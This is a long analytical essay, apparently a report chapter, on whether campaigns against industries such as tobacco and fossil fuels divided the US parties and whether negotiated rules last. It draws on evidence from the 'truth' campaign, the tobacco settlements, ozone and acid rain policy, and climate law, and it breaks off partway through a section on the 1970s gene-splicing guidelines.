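Florida settled its lawsuit against the tobacco industry in 1997 and in 1998 launched "truth", an advertising campaign in which teenagers confronted the industry. The American Legacy Foundation, created by the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states, took the campaign national in February 2000. In one well-known commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from tobacco. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates social programs, the foundation marketed its message the way companies market youth brands such as Nike and avoided telling teenagers not to smoke.

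The settlement barred the foundation from using its money for "any personal attack on, or vilification of," a person or company. The cigarette maker Lorillard argued that the commercials broke this rule, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2006. The rule gave the foundation a strong reason to rely on facts and on the companies' own words.

*The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) estimated the campaign's effect by following 8,904 adolescents, aged 12 to 17 at the start, through yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004. The commercials reached some of the country's 210 television markets more often than others, so the researchers could compare young people with different levels of exposure. They measured exposure in gross rating points, where 100 points equal an average of one viewing per person. They estimated the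 chance that someone who had never smoked would start, adjusting for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, family background and how rural each market was.

Every 10,000 points, or about 100 viewings, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. For example, 6.8% of the 20-year-olds who had not smoked before started at that age, compared with the model's estimate of 8.5% without the campaign. The researchers added up such differences and concluded that "truth" had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying smoking by the end of 2004.

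That figure counts first cigarettes, and many people who try one never become regular smokers. Exposure to the commercials was not random, so they may have reached more viewers in places where smoking was falling for other reasons. Youth smoking was already declining before 2000, and manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack when they settled in 1998. Freedman, Nelson and Feldman (2011) reviewed 27 studies and found that higher cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws also discourage young adults from starting. In an earlier evaluation of "truth", also summarized by CrimeSolutions, researchers attributed 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign. Some of them worked for the foundation that ran it.

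*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes a failed attempt at a controlled test, in which researchers bought extra "truth" advertising in two communities and compared them with similar ones. Students there were only slightly more likely to have noticed the campaign, and the researchers found no significant differences in smoking. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) found no link between exposure to antismoking commercials at 18 and starting to smoke a year or two later, but they pooled "truth" with state campaigns and studied people older than its main audience. The campaign probably reduced teenage smoking, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

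### The industry's own commercials

Philip Morris ran a youth campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, in which teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. Davis and colleagues surveyed students in 83 schools three times between 2000 and 2002. Students who remembered often seeing "truth" commercials had 25% lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely saw them. Students who remembered the Philip Morris commercials were no less likely to start smoking, and those who often saw them had 76% higher odds of forming an intention to smoke soon. But teenagers who dislike smoking may simply remember antismoking commercials better, and fewer than half the students completed all three surveys.

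Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) avoided the memory problem by combining television ratings with surveys of 103,172 students. The industry's commercials for young people had little relation to smoking, but its commercials for parents may have done harm. Among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of these was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that the head of Philip Morris's youth programs conceded at a trial that the programs aimed to delay smoking until age 18.

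Philip Morris had no interest in making effective commercials, so the failure of the industry's commercials doesn't prove that a campaign needs a villain. A better comparison is "The Real Cost", which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in 2014. It stressed addiction and damage to the smoker's appearance instead of attacking companies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, cite estimates that it kept between 348,000 and 587,000 young people from starting to smoke, a range that includes the figure for "truth". The campaigns ran more than a decade apart and the evaluations differ, so the estimates can't show which was better, but they do suggest that teenagers respond to more than one kind of message.

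Hostility to the industry may also change opinions more than behavior. Zulkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 966 young lesbian, bisexual and other sexual-minority women who smoked to see either ordinary antismoking messages or messages tailored to LGBTQ+ people. The tailored messages slightly strengthened beliefs and attitudes against the industry, which were associated with wanting to quit, but the two groups were about equally keen to quit afterward. Fewer than half the messages attacked the industry, so this was a weak test of the effect of hostility.

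The benefits of a campaign can fade when its funding ends. After Florida ended its own campaign, youth smoking was still falling in 2004, but Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) found that by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. All this research concerns smoking by young people, most of them too young to vote, so it is not evidence that anger at the companies helped to pass laws.

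### The settlement, and the bill that failed

In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The deal, which needed approval from Congress, would have brought federal regulation and given the companies some protection from lawsuits. Senator John McCain, a Republican, sponsored a tougher version that raised the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack, and the Commerce Committee approved it by 19 votes to 1. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase on working people. On June 17, 1998, 43 Democrats and 14 Republicans voted to end debate, three votes short of the 60 they needed.

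The tobacco companies moved the argument from their own conduct to taxes and the size of government, on which the parties already disagreed, so hostility to the industry did not keep the parties from dividing.

The attorneys general then settled without Congress. In November 1998, 46 states accepted about $206 billion over 25 years; the other four had separate deals. The companies agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, close their lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, and put internal documents online. The settlement is a contract that courts enforce, so a new government cannot simply repeal it, and it remains in force after 28 years. The hostile campaign ended in a negotiated agreement because the companies faced a worse outcome in court.

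The settlement did not require the states to spend the money on reducing smoking. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 states allocated about 30% of the money to health care, 23% to covering budget shortfalls and 3.5% to tobacco control. North Carolina gave half its share to a foundation that supports the economies of tobacco-growing communities.

The payments also gave states a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned of bankruptcy. Dozens of attorneys general, whose states had recently opposed it in court, asked for a smaller bond. Through policy feedback, the settlement had gained defenders who also, to some extent, defended the industry. The "truth" campaign had no such protection, and by 2009 its funding had fallen by more than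 half from its 2001 peak, according to Davis and colleagues.

### A federal law with Philip Morris's support

The FDA had claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress had not granted it. Philip Morris then endorsed FDA regulation and negotiated terms with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of its main critics. Rival companies called the resulting bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products would protect the best-selling brand. Campaigners kept up their attacks. The Campaign's *New CDC Study Shows Tobacco Marketing Influences Kids to Smoke* used new research to argue for regulation.

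The Tobacco Control Act passed the Senate in June 2009 by 79 votes to 17. Republicans voted for it 23 to 16, and Kay Hagan of North Carolina was the only Democrat to vote against it. Most House Republicans opposed it, though about 70 voted for it. The law lets the FDA regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes, and it banned fruit and candy flavors. But it exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavor, and it forbids the agency to ban all cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine. Some health advocates thought the law conceded too much to win Philip Morris's support. The compromise brought regulation after a decade of defeats, but it left the most dangerous products on sale.

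More than 180 countries have joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which has been in force since 2005 and obliges them to protect their policies from the industry's commercial interests. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it. Compliance varies widely among members. Chen and colleagues point out that in China, the regulator and the state tobacco company are essentially the same organization.

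### When unfriendly governments take over

The 2009 act has survived three changes of president, but that doesn't guarantee its enforcement. In 2022 the FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes, which most Black smokers prefer. Some Black leaders warned that police would use the ban as an excuse to harass Black people, while the NAACP, a civil rights organization, supported the ban. The Biden administration postponed a decision before the 2024 election, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. That April, without needing a vote in Congress, the federal health department laid off the staff of the Office on Smoking and Health and removed the head of the FDA's tobacco center.

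New Zealand's parliament passed one of the world's strictest tobacco laws in December 2022, by 76 votes to 43. It would have banned sales to anyone born since the start of 2009, a "generational" ban that gradually covers the whole population. It also required very low nicotine levels and cut the number of shops allowed to sell tobacco from about 6,000 to 600. The two main opposition parties, National and ACT, voted against it. They took office in late 2023 with a third party, New Zealand First, and repealed these measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect. The incoming finance minister had said that the continuing tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Advocates of broad coalitions predict this kind of reversal, and no shop or company had yet adapted to the rules and so gained a reason to defend them.

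Britain's generational ban began with more agreement. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, proposed it, and in April 2024 more Conservative MPs voted for the bill than against it, according to Full Fact's *Did the government's smoking ban bill only pass 'thanks to Labour'?* (2024). Sunak lost that year's election, and the Labour government brought the bill back. In November 2024, 23 Conservatives voted for it, 32 voted against and 61 were absent, according to Beyond the Vote, a website on parliamentary votes. Labour was united in favor, and the six Reform UK members present all voted against. In March 2025, 83 Conservatives supported an amendment to weaken the bill, but the Commons then passed it by 366 to 41. Conservative support shrank after the party went into opposition and Labour took over the policy, and a campaign's tone can hardly explain that change.

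The bill became law in April 2026. From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for retailers, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). *New year, new smokefree future*, a statement from the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, cites a projection that the policy will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. Nixon, who runs Philip Morris International's British business, called the act a step forward in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026). But the Conservative MP Bob Blackman, in *A smokefree UK is within our reach* (2026), complains of tobacco lobbying at the autumn party conferences and wants a levy on manufacturers. The ban's durability will remain untested until a government that opposes it takes office.

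### Why the parties divided less

Scientific agreement came long before the attack on the companies. The US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1993. More than half of the decline to today's level of roughly 11% happened before the 1994 hearing, so many of the people campaigners were turning against the industry had already quit smoking.

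Cigarettes are also unusually lethal. Blackman writes that tobacco can kill up to two-thirds of lifelong users. No smoker needs cigarettes to do a job or heat a home. The evidence of deceit came from the companies' own files, so Republicans could not easily dismiss it as Democratic propaganda. Campaigners against most other technologies would have neither advantage and would have to make accusations while experts still disagreed about the hazard.

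Tobacco farmers lived in Kentucky, Virginia and the Carolinas, which elected both Democrats and Republicans, so the industry had allies in both parties and neither could campaign wholeheartedly against it. In 2004 Congress ended tobacco price supports and required manufacturers to pay farmers about $10 billion in compensation. Many farmers left the business, which made the 2009 vote easier for legislators from those states.

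The companies tried to create a political division. Philip Morris financed the National Smokers Alliance, founded in 1993 to organize smokers around the claim that their rights were under attack. During the 1990s, the industry also gave a growing share of its political donations to Republicans. But smoke-free laws remained popular in conservative places. In 2002, 71% of Florida's voters approved a constitutional amendment banning smoking in most indoor workplaces.

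Hostility to the tobacco industry did not prevent support from both parties, but other conditions were so favorable that it is hard to say whether the hostility helped. The Senate's split in 1998 suggests that hostility alone was not enough.

### Blame that reached smokers

The "truth" campaign targeted the companies, but taxes and smoking bans affected smokers directly, and disapproval spread to them. In a 2004 study, Alison Chapple and colleagues interviewed 45 British lung cancer patients. Patients felt blamed for their illness whether or not they had smoked, and some hid it. The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, stopped hiring smokers in 2007. In a 2015 review of research on smoking stigma, Rebecca Evans-Polce and colleagues found that shame pushed some smokers to quit, while others hid their habit, withdrew from other people or relapsed.

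This burden falls more heavily on poorer people, because smoking has become concentrated among them. Blackman, whose parents both died from smoking, urges campaigners to treat smokers with compassion. The British ban follows that advice to some extent, since it penalizes selling tobacco to people under the age limit or buying it for them, but does not make smoking a crime.

Disapproval has probably also helped smoke-free laws last. Diners who are used to clean air complain when somebody lights up, so inspectors rarely have to step in. This supports the 2023 essay's idea that stigma can sustain a rule after officials lose interest. But the pressure works by making life unpleasant for addicted people, many of whom started smoking as teenagers.

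### The tobacco rules on the four tests

| Rule | Durability | Fit with the hazard | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US local and state smoke-free laws | Many in force for decades | Good, since they protect people who have to share the air | Modest, with support in conservative states |
| US settlement, 1998 | In force after 28 years | Good on advertising, poor on spending | Attorneys general of both parties signed |
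| US Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Still law, but with less enforcement capacity since 2025 | Partial, because menthol stayed legal | Most Senate Republicans for, most House Republicans against |
| WHO treaty | In force since 2005 | Good on paper, uneven in practice | Varies by country |
| New Zealand's law, 2022 | Main measures repealed after 14 months | Good in design, never tried | Government against opposition |
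| Britain's generational ban, 2026 | Untested | Good for future smokers, little help to current ones | Labour united, Conservatives split |

An experiment could show whether attacking an industry adds anything to a health warning. Researchers could use a streaming service to show randomly chosen teenagers commercials that attack tobacco companies, commercials about disease, or neither. A study with about 3,800 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the attacks if they cut the share who start smoking in a year from 8.5% to 6.8%, the difference that Farrelly and colleagues estimated at age 20. If health commercials cut the share to 7.5%, detecting the difference between the two kinds of commercials would take about 21,000 people per group. American teenagers now smoke so little that researchers might have to run the experiment in another country.

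Old polls and votes would be more useful for the question about parties. Researchers could compare what Republicans and Democrats thought of the tobacco companies before and after 1994, then search the companies' archived documents for when lobbyists began presenting regulation as a tax increase. If voters in both parties turned against the companies about equally but the parties' senators split in 1998, the lobbying would explain the split better than the campaigners' hostility would.

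## Did campaigners' choices divide the parties? American environmental law

Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and the Senate passed that year's Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0. Half a century later the parties were further apart on the environment than on almost any other subject. In a 2024 report, Heninger studied how this happened and advised newer movements to find allies in both parties. His advice is of little use if oil and coal companies would have divided the parties whatever environmentalists did.

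### When the gap opened

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which has regularly asked thousands of Americans whether the country spends too little on protecting the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap analyzed the answers from 1974 to 2012. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". The gap closed during the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70% of both parties wanted more spending. Over the next two decades Democrats' answers barely changed, while Republican support fell steeply. Gallup, which began asking about global warming in 1997, found a gap of 15 points between the parties that year and more than 50 in 2021.

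Falling support for government spending can't explain why the gap between the parties became wider on the environment than on other subjects. Some Republicans may have cared about clean air as much as ever but wanted smaller budgets, and Heninger acknowledges that support for spending in general fell in the early 1990s. But in a 2023 Pew poll about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress, the parties were 47 points apart on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on anything else.

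The split is also unusual internationally. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 wealthy countries whether they would change how they live and work to limit climate change. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country surveyed, and seven countries had no significant gap. Two of those seven, France and South Korea, have party conflict about as bitter as America's. So general polarization doesn't automatically divide people over the environment.

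### Counting laws and treaties

Heninger also argues that environmentalists got less done once the parties had divided. To test this, he listed every law in a Congressional Research Service summary of the major statutes that the EPA administers and in a Library of Congress guide. He added the major amendments and precursors he found in Wikipedia's articles on these laws, then sorted the full list by presidential term. Congress passed far more of these laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than in earlier or later decades.

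Treaties follow a similar pattern. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1992 it approved the United Nations climate convention without recording individual votes. Heninger counts four treaties that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001 but the Senate refused to ratify, though one of these is the Kyoto Protocol, which President Clinton never submitted to the Senate.

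The count shows a real slowdown, but partisan division is only one possible cause. Once Congress had passed framework laws on air, water, waste and endangered species, it had less left to do. Including amendments in the count only partly corrects for this, because the EPA can tighten its rules under an old law without Congress amending it. Congress could also still agree on some subjects, as in 2016, when the House voted 403 to 12 to overhaul the law on toxic chemicals.

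Heninger is more convincing when he disputes that a partisan fight made the cause more popular. On four Gallup questions about global warming, overall support was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Books mentioned ozone, acid rain and deforestation less often after the early 1990s, though mentions of climate change rose again from the mid-2000s. The fight drew in more people, as Schattschneider's theory would suggest, but they divided about evenly between the two sides.

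### Who ended the agreement?

In Heninger's account, environmentalists drifted into an alliance with the Democrats. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research in the early 1980s. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups made climate change a main cause and worked closely with Gore and other Democrats, but didn't look for an equally prominent Republican ally.

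Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, environmentalists' neglect of Republicans and several badly designed proposals gave fossil fuel companies the chance to ally with the party. Heninger thinks environmentalists had time to prevent this. McCright and Dunlap found that conservative think tanks published little that questioned climate science before 1996, and most of that came from the Marshall Institute.

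In 2025 a critic posted a mock academic review of Heninger's study on an online forum and recommended rejecting it. The critic accepted that the parties had split but found little evidence that the environmental movement's choices were responsible, unless Gore and Clinton count as part of the movement. The critic also argued that Heninger had ruled out several other explanations and credited the one that remained, which is a weak way to explain a complicated historical change. The critic added that Heninger hadn't worked out what environmentalists should have done differently or what would then have happened, and that they couldn't simply have produced a Republican Al Gore.

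The reviewer's rival explanation was that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests, and each was strong enough to win a party's support. On this view, the clash came in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

Pew's international survey gives this explanation some support. None of the seven countries without a significant gap (Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) is a large net exporter of fossil fuels, while Canada, which exports a lot of oil, had a gap of 26 points. But a large fossil fuel industry doesn't make division inevitable. Norway, a major oil and gas exporter that wasn't in the survey, has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991, and most of its parties signed a joint climate agreement in 2008.

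Endorsements also seem to matter less than Heninger implies. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, made its first presidential endorsement in 1984, for the Democrat Walter Mondale, but the gap between the parties' voters kept narrowing for the rest of the decade.

To make his case, Heninger would need letters or minutes from 1989 to 1996 showing that environmental groups ignored particular Republicans or think tanks that were open to an alliance. He would also need a reason to think those allies would have resisted their party's later turn. The reviewer would need to show that Republicans from coal and oil states turned first and that industry money came before their change of position. The League of Conservation Voters has scored congressional votes since the early 1970s, so researchers could check when different Republicans turned. New England Republicans held out longest,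 but both explanations predict that, because the region produced almost no fossil fuel and had many environmentalists.

The evidence so far supports the reviewer's view that Heninger has documented the split better than he has explained it. Another way to test the two explanations is to compare environmental problems that the parties handled differently.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science but promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Many shoppers stopped buying the spray cans, and federal agencies banned most of them in 1978, when cheap alternatives already existed. In 1980 manufacturers formed the Alliance for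 Responsible CFC Policy to fight further limits.

Conflict helped restart the process. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA in 1984 and won a timetable for deciding on new rules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont and the Alliance said they would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further, requiring wealthy countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it.

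DuPont, the leading CFC producer, agreed to a phase-out only after the Senate had approved the treaty, although the company had already accepted some limits. On March 4, 1988, its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Senate approved the treaty on March 14 by 83 votes to 0. The next day a panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

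DuPont could afford to change its position because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell substitutes at higher prices. A treaty also kept foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Ozone and climate rules look alike in Wilson's typology because a few firms pay and everyone benefits, but the firms that paid for the ozone rules also stood to gain from them.

The issue still drew partisan attacks. President George H. W. Bush mocked Gore as "ozone man" during the 1992 campaign, and in 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, introduced a bill to repeal the phase-out. The bill failed. American companies were about to end nearly all CFC production and had little reason to go back. The treaty has now been in force for almost 38 years, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066.

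### Acid rain

The acid rain program is a better test of Heninger's claim about bipartisan law, because it hurt part of the fossil fuel industry. Sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was making rain acidic and damaging lakes and forests. Congress argued throughout the 1980s about whether to limit these emissions, mostly along regional lines. Northeastern members of both parties wanted cuts, while members from the Midwest and Appalachia defended high-sulfur coal and cheap electricity.

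Bush, who had campaigned as an environmentalist, proposed a solution that drew on the work of the Environmental Defense Fund. The government would cap total emissions and give plants tradable allowances, each permitting one ton. Suppose one plant can remove a ton of sulfur dioxide for $200 and another for $600. If the second pays the first $400 to remove an extra ton, each is $200 better off and total emissions are the same. The program became part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which passed the Senate 89 to 10 and the House 401 to 25.

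Monitors in the smokestacks measured the results. Power plants emitted 15.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990. Their emissions fell below the permanent cap of 8.95 million tons by 2007, three years ahead of the deadline, and below one million tons by 2020. In a 2013 review, the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins found that the program cost much less than its critics had predicted. They cautioned that railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming cheaper, so trading was only partly responsible for the success. Later pollution rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the decline after 2007.

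Most of the law's benefit turned out to be to human health rather than to lakes, because sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that kill people who breathe them. The law therefore did more good than its drafters' account of the hazard suggested. It also shows that a Republican president could still impose costs on coal companies in 1990, when the conflict of interests had not yet become a conflict between the parties.

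### Climate laws and treaties

In 1993, Clinton proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). Because it taxed energy instead of carbon dioxide emissions, it covered nuclear power and hydropower, which release almost no carbon dioxide when they generate electricity. It exempted wind and solar power. When the administration granted exemptions to some industries, others asked for them too. The House passed the tax in a budget bill by 219 to 213, with no Republican votes. Senate Democrats then replaced it with a 4.3-cent increase in the gasoline tax. David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, was one of the energy tax's main opponents. Republicans campaigned against the energy tax in 1994 and won the House, though the tax was only one of several issues.

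In July 1997 the Senate was still united on climate policy, voting 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Environmentalists wanted such a treaty, and that December Gore flew to Japan to rescue negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for rich countries. The Clinton administration signed it the next year, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Surveys before and after the publicity over Kyoto found that overall support for action had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

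Heninger considers both proposals mistakes that made it easy to rally people against environmentalism. The reviewer asked whether they might have been reasonable gambles that failed. On Kyoto, Heninger has the stronger argument, because the Senate had announced its opposition in advance.

Environmental groups later tried to build the broad coalition that Heninger recommends. In 2007 several of them, including the Environmental Defense Fund, joined DuPont, General Electric and other large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership, which asked Congress to cap greenhouse gases and let companies trade allowances, as the acid rain program did. Both 2008 presidential nominees supported such a system. The House passed a version in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with 8 Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents called the plan "cap and tax", although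 a Republican president had introduced the same method 19 years earlier. The political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the defeat partly on advocates for relying on deals with companies while conservative activists organized voters.

The failure is a problem for advocates of broad coalitions, although the attempt came nearly two decades after the parties began to separate. It is just as much a problem for those who blame hostility toward the industry, because climate activists made fossil fuel companies their main target largely after this defeat. The gap between the parties was already wide in 2012, when the writer Bill McKibben argued that "movements require enemies" as he was helping to start a campaign to persuade universities and pension funds to sell their shares in these companies.

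In 2022 Democrats gave up on limits and instead passed subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act. The vice president had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Much of the resulting factory investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the energy tax credits. The next year, most of those still in Congress voted for the law that cut the credits back. That law also passed the Senate on a vice president's tie-breaking vote. The credit for buying electric cars ended in September 2025, and wind and solar projects got early deadlines, but credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries largely survived. The act had created defenders, but they mostly did not protect the provisions that Republican voters associated with Democrats.

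### What is left of the federal rules

Because Congress never capped greenhouse gases, presidents relied on the Clean Air Act of 1970 to regulate them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the law covers these gases, and in 2009 the EPA found that they endanger public health. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles and power plants.

The EPA revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026, along with all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. On September 14 it repealed most of the Biden administration's 2024 rules for power plants, a step it says will save $310 billion (EPA, 2026), and proposed to repeal the rest. According to ABC7 New York's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026), the agency expects to make the second repeal final in 2027, and that repeal could prevent future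 administrations from regulating these emissions. Courts may still overturn the decisions. But *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a commentary on Watts Up With That? by an opponent of the rules, reported in August that six months after opponents challenged the February repeal, the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments.

The benefits lost will probably be much larger than the savings. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal alone are worth more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. It projects that the repeal and the changes to vehicle rules, one of which is still a proposal, would together cause 95,000 additional premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, because the same plants and vehicles emit other pollutants besides greenhouse gases.

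The power plant rules had little time to cut emissions. The Supreme Court blocked Obama's version in 2016 before it took effect, and the 2024 version set its main deadlines in the 2030s. Yet by 2019 power plants' carbon dioxide emissions had fallen 33% from their 2005 level, slightly more than Obama's plan had required by 2030, mainly because cheaper gas, wind and solar power replaced coal.

### A climate treaty with Republican votes

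Refrigerants help distinguish the effect of a rule's subject from the effect of which industry it hurts. Companies replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. The amendment requires the United States to cut production and use by 85% by 2036, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*.

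American manufacturers already had substitutes to sell. Congress ordered the same cut in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Trump signed in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022) reports that some Republicans urged him to send the Senate the treaty as well, but that he never did. President Biden submitted it, and the Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 to 27. The 21 Republicans who voted for it had all opposed the Inflation Reduction Act six weeks earlier. *The Kigali Amendment*, a Georgetown law article, attributes the difference largely to the measures' expected effects on business, since the treaty did not regulate fossil fuels.

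This supports the reviewer's explanation. In the same year and on the same hazard, many Republicans accepted a rule that helped domestic manufacturers, and none accepted one that threatened oil and coal. But 27 Republicans voted against a treaty that the affected industry wanted, whereas none had opposed the Montreal Protocol in 1988. By 2022, some Republicans may have been voting against measures because of the subject itself.

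The second Trump administration then weakened the refrigerant rules. In May 2026 the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying new HFC equipment. Manufacturers objected. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick 2026) describes a company that had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. "You're basically rewarding the companies that did not invest," said John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. CFC makers and users founded the group in 1980, under a different name, to resist regulation.

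Three trade associations sued over parts of the new rule, and one called the change of deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Eighteen Democratic-led states also sued (SEJ, 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*). On the other side, Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The industry's support did not prevent the delay, but the 85% cut is written into the 2020 law, and only Congress can remove it.

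### How the ozone and climate rules fared

| Test | Ozone and refrigerants | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted? | Treaty in 1987, then a phase-out of CFCs. HFC law in 2020 | No national cap. EPA rules from 2010 and subsidies in 2022 |
| Lasted? | CFC phase-out intact. Some HFC deadlines delayed in 2026 | Subsidies cut after three years. Vehicle rules and most power plant rules repealed in 2026 |
| Fitted the hazard? | Well, though one set of substitutes warmed the climate | Partly. Subsidies favored clean energy but set no limit on emissions |
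| Parties divided? | None opposed in 1988. Republicans split 21 to 27 in 2022 | Senate united against Kyoto's terms in 1997, then almost complete division |

The Inflation Reduction Act was a poor fit partly because the parties were divided. Without 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats had to use the budget procedure, which let them pay a utility to build a wind farm but not order it to close a coal plant. The ozone negotiators faced no organized party opposition, so they could set a date by which production had to stop.

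## Do negotiated rules last? Gene splicing and embryo research

The companies that made CFCs could accept the Montreal Protocol partly because they expected to sell the substitutes. Biologists had no substitutes to sell when they accepted limits on gene splicing in the 1970s and on embryo research in Britain in 1990, yet both sets of limits are still in force. In the United States, where embryo research became part of the argument over abortion, stem cell policy has changed with the president.

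### Scientists pause their own work

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and inserting it into another, usually a bacterium that copies it every time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972. Some biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape and make people ill, and the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have created one. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until the danger was better understood. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

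In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead under containment matched to the estimated risk. The rules would start strict and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments would have to wait, including any using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

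The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into its Guidelines of June 1976. Talbot describes four levels of physical containment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, P3 drew air inward through the whole laboratory, and at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, relied on weak bacteria. For EK2 and EK3, researchers altered a laboratory strain so that it needed nutrients available only in the laboratory and would die without them. Stronger containment of one kind could make up for weaker containment of the other, so a scientist splicing random fragments of monkey DNA could choose between P4 with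 EK2 and P3 with EK3.

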